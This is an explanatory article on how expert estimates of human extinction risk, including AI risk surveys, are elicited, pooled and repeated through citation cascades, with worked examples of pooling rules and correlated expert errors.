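# Expert estimates of human extinction risk: how they are combined, and how published figures shape later analyses

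## What an extinction estimate says, and what a citation cascade is

An estimate of human extinction risk is a numerical judgment of how likely humanity is to die out, or to lose its future in some comparably final way, within a given period. Philosophers, astronomers, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and forecasters have published such estimates since the 1990s, for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Other people reuse these figures in papers, cost-benefit models, newspapers and government documents, so readers often see a figure secondhand, with part of the original wording missing.

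The figure 5% appears in several sources with different meanings. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a 5% chance of extinction through superintelligent AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) obtained 5% from two different questions to researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) also includes a 5% figure, and *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, quotes another from the same institute's poll of college graduates.

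| Who answered | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at an Oxford conference, 2008 | Superintelligent AI kills all humans | Before 2100 | None |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None given | None |
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | The overall effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | The long run | Such machines exist at some point |
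| 912 college graduates | Humanity dies out from any cause | By 2100 | None |
| AI experts on a standing panel, 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2050 | AI progresses rapidly by 2030 |

The median in every row is 5%, but each row is for a different event. Only the Oxford participants and the college graduates gave a figure for extinction alone. The catastrophe in the last row could leave about seven billion people alive.

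### Reading the figure

Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, restated in *Existential Risk*, includes both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for desirable development. A person's probability of such a catastrophe through AI is informally called their p(doom). Civilisational collapse is different from both, since people might survive it and rebuild. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) groups all of these under existential risk. That suits a comparison of methods, but anyone who takes a number from such a collection has to check which event it refers to.

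Specifying a time period can change estimates less than one would expect. When Grace and colleagues asked another 655 researchers about extinction or disempowerment "within the next 100 years", the median was still 5%, and the mean was 14.4% instead of 16.2%. Either most respondents expect any such disaster fairly soon, or they did not give the time limit much weight.

An extinction estimate can depend heavily on the conditions attached to it. Someone who accepts a 5% risk if high-level machine intelligence is built, but sees only a 50% chance that it ever will be, should use 2.5% in a calculation about the actual future. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 5% by 2050 for a world of rapid AI progress and 1% for a world of slow progress.

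An estimate also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the audience answered nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Self-selection may explain part of the gap, since the audience chose to attend, but the paper also lists answer ranges, an extra phrase in the question and two years of AI progress as likely reasons. Selection may affect the researchers' figure too, because only 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

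Finally, an estimate depends on the kind of average used. Neither the median nor the mean is wrong, but choosing one over the other can triple the published figure. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. For example, if five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same figures that Grace and colleagues got from their 1,321 researchers. If the highest answer rose to 90%, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%, because the median describes a middling respondent while the mean gives weight to the minority with high numbers.

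### Probability without a record

For many risks, people can estimate a probability by counting past events. Insurers, for example, know how often houses burn, and they expect next year's fires to resemble last year's. A subjective probability instead measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen. The person starts with a prior belief and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it as evidence arrives. Beard and colleagues stress that the person should also give their reasons, so that others can challenge them.

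Extinction estimates are mostly subjective because there is no series of human extinctions to count. The record of lesser disasters may also understate the danger, because if an ancient catastrophe had killed off humanity's ancestors, nobody would be here to find its traces. Researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow.

Extinction risk can be estimated by extrapolating from smaller events, but the gap between those events and extinction is enormous. titotal used data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which death tolls follow a regular statistical curve, and extended the curve to the whole of humanity. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, an estimate titotal advises against taking seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude, but the extrapolation needs seven more, and a slight downward bend in the curve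 would cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more. Beard and colleagues cite two analyses of the pandemic risk from laboratory influenza research that used the same simple model but produced estimates more than seven orders of magnitude apart. For AI, there are hardly any data on smaller events to extrapolate from, and every AI source in their review relied at least partly on opinion.

Opinion, in turn, depends on elicitation, the procedure by which a researcher draws probabilities from people. The college graduates in the table gave 5% when they answered in percentages. The institute then showed respondents from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median for extinction by 2100 fell to 1 in 15 million. titotal suspects that 5% is what a modest person offers about an unfamiliar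 danger. In titotal's example, an imaginary friend called Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, gives 5% for a major eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years because anything lower would sound overconfident, while the best scientific figure is about 0.007%.

### Annual and century risk

Published figures come in different units of time. If the chance of extinction in any one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through a hundred such years in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The risk over the century is therefore

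1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, included an extinction risk of 0.1% a year in its discount rate, which comes to 9.5% a century. Multiplying the annual risk by 100 gives nearly the same result when the risk is that small, but at 1% a year the century risk is 63%, not 100%. A risk of 5% a century is equivalent to about 0.05% a year, or 1 in 1,950.

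The formula assumes the same risk every year, which suits asteroids better than AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave median estimates of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 for an AI catastrophe as the institute defines it. If those medians were one person's forecast, they would imply a risk of roughly 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about half that afterwards.

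### Guesses, surveys, panels and tournaments

The easiest way to get an estimate is to take one person's guess. Beard and colleagues observe that people often seem more willing to accept the judgment of one well-known individual than that of a group. They also note that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but that few people who publish such guesses report having had any.

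A survey averages many guesses in the hope that individual errors cancel. Errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent, which is doubtful when the respondents belong to a close-knit field and answer at the same conference. Averages for separate steps also can't be reliably multiplied together. For example, a group's median chance that somebody builds superintelligence, multiplied by its median chance that the superintelligence then kills everyone, can differ substantially from the group's median for the whole event.

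Structured panels also let members learn from one another. In the Delphi technique, developed by the American research organisation RAND, members answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, often over several rounds. Beard and colleagues found few examples of such methods in the field and want it to use them more.

Organisers of a forecasting tournament add incentives and, for questions that resolve soon enough, scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months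 of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either group towards the other. No tournament can pay out on extinction, so a good score on the near-term questions is at best indirect evidence of accuracy on the long-term ones.

### Greenberg's citation network

Texts that repeat an estimate can thus leave out many of its details. A citation cascade is a pattern in which many works repeat one source, directly or through each other, so that a single estimate looks like many. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a medical claim that had spread in much this way. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also forms in and injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists treated this as likely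 or established.

Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, and narrowed 766 potentially relevant papers to 242 that discussed the claim. Greenberg classed the 675 citations on the claim in these papers as supportive, neutral or critical, and built a network with papers as nodes and citations as links. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers. The links formed 220,553 chains of papers supporting the claim and 28 against it.

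The claim rested on very little data. An algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages identified ten papers as the network's authorities. Only four of them reported experiments on the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of those four probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers had results that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, together found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of 35 patients. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to experimental data and the other six received 6%, a pattern that Greenberg calls citation bias.

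Greenberg calls growth without new data "amplification". Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, while chains of these citations increased 777-fold, because later papers cited reviews that contained no experiments. Four reviews by a single research group appeared in 95% of all chains.

Greenberg calls the remaining distortions invention. One paper reported no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations had contributed to 7,848 citation chains. In another case, a paper suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper stated as fact that they come first. Nine of the 37 citations for that narrower claim were to papers with nothing on the subject.

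To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors also cited the contrary evidence available to them, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities. Eight of nine successful grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health also showed citation bias or invention.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim is true, and a single claim cannot establish how common the pattern is. Other fields provide some evidence. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes heavy mutual citation among 51 follow-up studies of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, while an article that questioned the operation received two citations. In the literature on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found authors 1.5 times as likely to cite a publication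 that reported harm as one that did not. Extinction estimates differ from all these cases because their citation chains end in a questionnaire or somebody's considered guess rather than in something observed, such as muscle samples.

### Information cascades

Greenberg thought the amyloid belief was possibly an information cascade, an idea from economics that is easy to confuse with a citation cascade. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) explains it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better restaurant, and each has a private tip, equally reliable, for one or the other. Suppose 99 of the tips favour B, but the person with the tip for A arrives first and goes in. The second person infers that tip, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and chooses A. She would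 have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way, as does everyone after, until all hundred are at A.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) define a cascade as a situation in which a person's action no longer depends on that person's private information. By their formula, if each private signal is right 70% of the time, a long series of people choosing in turn will settle on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so the group is only slightly more accurate. Because a cascade rests on what the first few people knew, a little public news can overturn it. Greenberg doubts that this holds in medicine, where contradicted claims may persist.

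An information cascade can happen without citations. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who puts the danger from mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules) at 5%. A few others anchor on that number, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position. If the first figure had been 0.1%, that might have become the norm. A citation cascade, by contrast, can arise because writers are rushed or have a tight word limit, even if they have no estimate of their own to suppress. Patiently tracing a figure's provenance, the chain of documents leading back to the people who gave it, will expose a citation cascade, but it won't reveal deference among survey respondents. If a thousand researchers answer 5% partly because they have read that researchers think 5%, their answers look the same in the survey as a thousand independent estimates.

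### When reuse becomes a problem

Repeating earlier findings is also a normal part of scholarship. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, calls the use of earlier publications an essential building block of knowledge, and Greenberg grants that many medical cascades rest on sound data, which authors repeat because they trust their colleagues. Nobody can survey thousands of AI researchers afresh for every paper. A thousand papers can quote one survey without harm if they quote it correctly and make clear that it is one survey. Repetition does harm when it drops the conditions, changes the meaning or makes one source look like several. Such errors are not rare. *MyCites* reports a check of 306 citations in ecology in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the statement at all.

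An estimate's conditions can be stated in about a line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of survey respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome, conditional on AI that can outperform humans on all tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". It gives the period and the kind of average, but omits the median of 5% and doesn't mention that the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Respondents who expected humanity to survive but lose power are therefore counted as predicting extinction. The references for the sentence are to Wikipedia, the campaign group PauseAI and a different survey.

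A figure's meaning can also change in the report that first publishes it. The online discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, about the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, records one such case. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average was 23%. The institute reported this as a plain probability, then restored the question's wording after critics objected. Even titotal, whose subject is the unreliability of these numbers, correctly quotes the college graduates' 1 in 15 million, but a few lines later mistakenly contrasts their 5% with 1 in 30 million, their figure for extinction caused by AI.

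Double counting is harder to spot, because each citation may be accurate on its own. Grace and colleagues' two figures of 5% in the table come from the same survey, and nearly all of the 1,321 respondents for one figure are among the 2,704 for the other. A news story about that survey, and a paper that cites the news story, would add two references but no new respondents. The Oxford figure from 2008 comes from a separate survey, but its respondents were estimating the chance that superintelligent AI kills every human before 2100, so their 5% does not confirm a 5% estimate for extinction or disempowerment with no time limit.

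## Methods for combining expert judgments, 1961 to the 2020s

A group's published estimate of extinction risk usually combines many answers into one number. Statisticians call this pooling, and the choice of rule matters a great deal when the answers lie far apart. Suppose five experts put the chance of human extinction this century at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Three common rules give different results: the mean is 13.2%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 3.5%.

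### The mean, the median and the log-odds pool

The linear pool gives 13.2%. It is the average of the stated probabilities, weighted if some experts deserve more trust than others:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where the weights *w* add up to 1. The statistician Mervyn Stone analysed it in 1961 under the name "opinion pool". With equal weights, the expert who says 50% supplies 10 of the 13.2 percentage points, and the one who says 0.1% supplies 0.02. The linear pool preserves a minority's alarm but loses nearly all information about how low the low answers are.

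The median is 5%. Francis Galton recommended the median for group estimates in 1907, arguing that the mean gives people more influence the more extreme their estimates are. A single expert can't move the median far, but it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle one.

The log-odds pool gives 3.5%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% is odds of 1, 5% is 1/19 and 0.1% is 1/999. The pool averages the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking their geometric mean:

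*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and then *P* = *O*/(1 + *O*).

For the five experts, *O* is about 0.036. The economist Michael Bacharach discussed this kind of logarithmic pooling in the 1970s. The method has to use odds because geometric means of the probabilities themselves would give a 3.0% chance of extinction and an 84.2% chance of survival, which add up to only 87.2%.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Log-odds pool |
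|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 0.0001% in place of 0.1% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0 in place of 0.1% | 13.2% | 5% | 0 |
| 99.9% in place of 50% | 23.2% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Four copies of the 50% answer | 27.0% | 30% | 11.1% |

When one of five equally weighted experts lowers an estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001%, that expert's odds fall by a factor of about a thousand. The log-odds pool depends on ratios, so the pooled odds fall by the fifth root of a thousand, or a factor of about four. The mean falls by only about 0.02 percentage points, because it depends on the absolute change in the expert's estimate, which is about a tenth of a percentage point.

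### Splitting the question and updating the answer

In *Combining Probability Distributions*, Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the rules statisticians had proposed by then. Much of that literature is about which sensible properties a rule preserves, and two of these properties bear directly on extinction estimates.

A pooling method satisfies marginalization if pooling a broad event gives the same result as pooling its separate parts and adding them up. Suppose each of the five experts thinks that half of the extinction risk comes from AI and half from everything else. The linear pool gives 6.6% for each half, which adds up to its 13.2% for the total risk. The log-odds pool gives 1.6% for each half, which adds up to 3.2% instead of its 3.5% for the total risk. The medians add up here, but only because all five experts split their risk in the same way. Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not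 log odds*, describes three experts who consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The log-odds pool then gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, and the medians add up to only 75%. An analyst could rescale the figures to total 100%, but Mennen objects that the estimate for one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

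External Bayesianity, which Albert Madansky of RAND proposed in 1964, requires a pooling method to give the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling, provided all the experts agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the five experts learn something they all consider three times as likely in a world headed for extinction as in one that isn't. Each triples their odds of extinction. The log-odds pool rises to 9.7% and the median to 13.6%, in either order. The linear pool gives 23.4% if the experts update first, but 31.4% if the analyst averages their estimates and then updates the average.

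That discrepancy arises only if the linear pool's weights stay fixed. Evidence for extinction also supports the experts who expected it, and an analyst who shifts weight towards them in proportion to how well they predicted the evidence gets 31.4% in either order. Genest had proved in 1984 that, when more than two outcomes are possible, no rule has both properties in general unless it adopts one expert's answers. The choice between the properties therefore depends on how the combined estimate will be used. Someone who wants to add up risks from several causes, for example, needs marginalization.

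### Extremizing

Averaging can leave an estimate too close to 50%. Mennen gives the example of two experts who start from 50%, then each find separate evidence of three to one against a claim. Each now says 25%, so averaging gives 25%, but the combined evidence is nine to one against, so the right answer is 10%. Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the estimate away from 50%. Ville Satopää and colleagues tested it in 2014 on the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized log-odds pool scored best, with powers between about 1.2 and 3.9.

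The same two answers can require a correction down or up, depending on where the experts started. Mennen points out that if the two experts had started at 10% and each found evidence that raised them to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. For the five experts, raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5 turns 3.5% into 0.7%. But if they all started from a prior of 1%, the evidence moved them up to 3.5%, and making that move 1.5 times as large in log odds gives 6.3%.

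The ambiguity gets worse as the group grows. If ten experts with separate evidence all say 25%, their combined evidence should make them almost certain of "no" if they started from 50%, but almost certain of "yes" if they started from 10%. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proves more generally that, as the number of experts grows, no rule that uses only their stated probabilities can guarantee a forecast closer to a fully informed observer's than always saying 50%. On geopolitical questions, analysts can fit the extremizing power to past results. For extinction, they have no past results and no agreed starting point, so an extremized estimate mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions.

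### Very small probabilities

Forecasters disagree about whether one very low estimate should be able to pull down a whole group's combined estimate. Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, recommends the log-odds pool as the default. In Sevilla's main example, an outsider who knows little about a danger says 10%, while an insider with good information says 1 in 1,000. Sevilla argues that the combined estimate should change noticeably if the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead. The mean stays at about 5%, but the log-odds pool falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Sevilla also cites external Bayesianity and the method's record on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With extra weight on recent forecasts, the log-odds pool had an average squared error of 0.116, against 0.122 for the mean.

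That record does not cover the very low probabilities that extinction estimates can involve. Forecasts in the Metaculus comparison ranged only from 1% to 99%, so it could not test how either rule handles a forecast of one in a million.

Among Mennen's arguments for the mean is that log odds have no limits, so a single unreliable person can move the pooled estimate as far as they like. Another is that an extreme probability need not come from strong evidence. Suppose two people predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence a chance of about one in a million, while the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second person is the one claiming special knowledge, even though the first gives the more extreme number. Extinction may be similar, since someone who starts with a prior of one in a million needs no evidence to stay there but a lot to reach 10%.

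Mennen also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not their logarithms. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk of extinction is above 1%. Four of the five experts put the risk at 1% or more. If the remaining expert lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the log-odds pool drops below the threshold and the group rejects the precaution, although the change is too small to affect anyone's expected losses.

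A commenter on Mennen's essay gives the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is implausibly high for a lottery, while the log-odds pool gives roughly 1 in 20 million. Another commenter gives an example in which the tenth person is better informed. Ten people estimate their chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate 1 in 100 million from the sequence's length. The tenth says 1 in 10 after looking up the sequence and finding it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten estimates are the same in both examples, so a formula that uses only the estimates cannot be right in both.

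The best way to combine estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If they use rival models and one model is roughly right but nobody knows which, the mean is the correct rule. Sevilla accepts this, and recommends the median when the data include badly calibrated outliers. The log-odds pool makes most sense when very low answers come from people with better information, which surveys about extinction give little reason to assume. The college graduates' median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million because the institute asked the question differently, not because they had learned more about extinction. This is a reason not to let one tiny answer cut a pooled estimate to a quarter of its value, but it is equally a reason not to let casual high answers dominate a mean. If a study publishes the individual answers, readers can see how much its headline figure depends on the rule used to combine them.

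The problem is worst when an expert answers exactly zero, because a single zero makes the log-odds pool zero whatever everyone else says. If another expert answers 100%, the pool is undefined. Analysts often replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on which one they pick. If the lowest of the five answers is zero, replacing it with 0.1% gives 3.5%, with 0.0001% gives 0.9%, and with one in a quadrillion gives 0.014%. Dropping the expert gives 8.1%, more than double the estimate from substituting 0.1%. The mean and the median can include a zero unchanged. It is better to ask whether the expert meant "impossible" or "too small to bother with" and, if that is no longer possible, to report how many people answered zero.

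### Cooke's calibration questions

Every rule described so far can give some experts more weight than others. In 1988, Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed basing the weights on how well experts answer calibration questions, a method now called the classical model. As Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, experts give a median for each unknown quantity and a range they consider 90% likely to contain the true value. Some of these quantities are the subject of the study. The others are the calibration questions, which come from the same field and whose answers the analysts know or will soon know, but the experts don't.

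Analysts then give each expert two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for information. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's results would be if their stated probabilities were right. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about one true value should fall outside its range. An accurate expert would have at least three outside about 7% of the time, at least four 1% of the time, and at least five 0.2% of the time. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ones, such as 3% to 90% for a proportion. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight in a linear pool, except that experts below a cutoff for accuracy get a weight of zero. Accuracy affects the weights much more than information does, because it varies between experts by orders of magnitude, while information varies by a factor of about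 three.

The classical model has a better record than most methods in this field. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 professional studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the studies when the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them, an easy test. In a harder test, they set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that combines accuracy and information. The advantage came from information, which was double that of equal weights, while statistical accuracy was about a quarter lower.

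The cutoff can also leave very few experts in the pool. In simulations with eight experts and 20 calibration questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that optimised weights fell almost entirely on one or two people. These weights did little or no better than equal weights on new questions, while weights without the optimised cutoff clearly did better. If such a cutoff left only one of the five experts, the group's estimate could be anything from 0.1% to 50%.

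Suitable calibration questions are hard to find for extinction. Colson and Cooke's ideal subject is something like a new substance's toxicity in humans, which scientists could measure in principle and for which they have related measurements, such as its effects on animals. They consider the method inappropriate where a field has no relevant measurements, and cite the view that predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. An analyst could ask AI researchers about next year's benchmark scores, but the results would be as indirect as those of a forecasting tournament. The test would also need to be long. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an argument that ten questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546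 judgments.

The choice of which forecasters to trust can matter more than the choice of formula for combining their estimates. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts. Averaging those two medians gives 1.7% and averaging their log-odds gives 1.1%, so the formulas differ much less than the groups do.

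### The effective number of independent experts

Weighting experts can't help much when they all make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on that number "tend to be remarkably low".

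The simplest case takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors average out to zero in the long run, each error has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²]/*n*² = (σ²/*n*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

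With *m* independent experts the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, five experts are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, while 100 and 1,000 experts are both equivalent to about 3.3, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ. Averaging 100 estimates would cut the typical error to a tenth of one expert's if the estimates were independent, but only to about 55% at a correlation of 0.3. If the errors of the 2,704 researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' survey had a correlation of even 0.05, those researchers would be equivalent to about 20 independent experts. The survey would still measure what researchers believe far more precisely than 20 interviews could, but it would be much weaker evidence of whether they are right.

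Researchers can measure how much correlated errors weaken a panel of judges when the answers are known. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by whether one statement followed from the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

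The formula also leaves out any error that everyone shares on every question. If all experts say 5% about unfamiliar dangers out of modesty, as titotal suspects, adding more experts doesn't reduce that bias. Discussion may not remove a shared error either. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model narrowed the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. People bring more varied knowledge to a discussion than copies of one model do, but a panel that reaches agreement through discussion could still share an error.

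### Counting the same evidence four times

Counting the same estimate more than once in an average gives it extra weight, which can distort the result considerably. If a reviewer finds the 50% expert's figure in four papers and counts it as four opinions, the mean of the five experts' answers rises from 13.2% to 27.0% and the median from 5% to 30%. The error grows faster when a reader updates on each copy as new evidence.

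Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability of extinction, which is odds of 1 to 99. A study then reports findings that are three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by three, which gives 3 to 99, or about 3%. But this person never sees the study itself. They read four papers that cite it, mistake them for four separate findings, and multiply by three for each:

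(1/99) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/99, a probability of 45%.

The intermediate steps are 3%, 8% and 21%. The final figure of 45% would have been right if the four papers had contained independent findings of that strength. A reader can't find the mistake by checking the arithmetic and has to know where the papers' claim came from.

Many real cases lie in between, with sources that partly overlap. In the model of *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), if experts are equally good and each pair has the same correlation, the log odds should move by one expert's shift times the effective number of experts. Four sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6 independent ones, so the reader in the example should multiply the odds by 3^1.6, or about 5.8, and arrive at 5.5%.

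### Why nobody knows the correlation

The correlation between experts' errors, ρ, is therefore one of the most important numbers in any pooled extinction estimate, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, so that each expert's errors can be calculated. Kohli could compare nine judges over 1,000 questions, but extinction is a single question, and nobody would be left to score the estimates if it happened.

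Analysts can use questions that resolve sooner in place of questions about extinction, if they assume that experts who err together about the near future also err together about extinction. Even then, learning how experts' errors are related takes a great deal of data. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that when experts' information can be correlated in any way, the number of resolved questions needed to find a nearly optimal pooling rule grows exponentially with the number of experts. If their information is independent given the outcome, the number needed doesn't depend on how many experts there are. Analysts can therefore avoid the data problem by assuming independence, but that assumption is in doubt.

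The spread of experts' answers does not measure how correlated their errors are. If five experts all say 5%, they may have reached a sound conclusion separately, read the same report, or heard one another's answers. Widely scattered answers can also have correlated errors, if every answer is too high by a different amount.

Nor does agreement imply copying. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information, and this can happen even if they never communicate. Two astronomers who work from the same catalogue of asteroids will tend to make the same errors about the chance of an impact. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives a formula for such cases. If a forecaster's error is a mixture of error from shared documents, with weight *s*, and error from private ones, with weight 1 − *s*, and both kinds are equally noisy,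 then the correlation between two forecasters is

*s*²/(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²).

A weight of 0.4 on shared documents is enough for a correlation of 0.31, about the value at which 100 experts are worth three.

Common evidence and copying both reduce the effective number of independent estimates, but they need to be checked differently. When experts rely on common evidence, their agreement is as reliable as that evidence, which a critic can examine directly. Copied answers depend on one person's judgment, which may have had little support. A survey can partly separate the two by asking respondents for their reasons and which published estimates they had already seen. However, people forget where they got a number, and someone who has read that experts say 5% may sincerely give reasons for 5% that they thought of afterwards.

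## The first figures and the 2008 Oxford survey, 1996 to 2017

Individual authors published the early estimates of human extinction risk, usually in a single sentence of a book or essay. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie called humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent", a passage that Aird (2020) quotes in a database of existential risk estimates. Bostrom (2006), in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, an essay for the World Economic Forum, reported Leslie as arguing that the risk "exceeds 30%". The two figures are nearly equivalent, but Bostrom's version omits "perhaps" and turns an encouraging remark into a warning. If the risk were constant, 30% over five centuries would be 6.9% a century, lower than the figures that later became typical.

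Even so, Leslie's estimate was far above what a purely statistical argument gives. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott assumed only that people today don't live at a special point in humanity's history. On that assumption, there is a 95% chance that the present falls within the middle 95% of that history, so humanity's future should last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species about 200,000 years old, that means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The same reasoning gives a risk of about 0.25% over five centuries, less than a hundredth of Leslie's, because the calculation leaves out nuclear weapons and every other new danger. Aird's database lists Gott's result as 5%, which is the chance that humanity's future falls outside the range at either end, and half of that is the chance of lasting longer than 7.8 million years.

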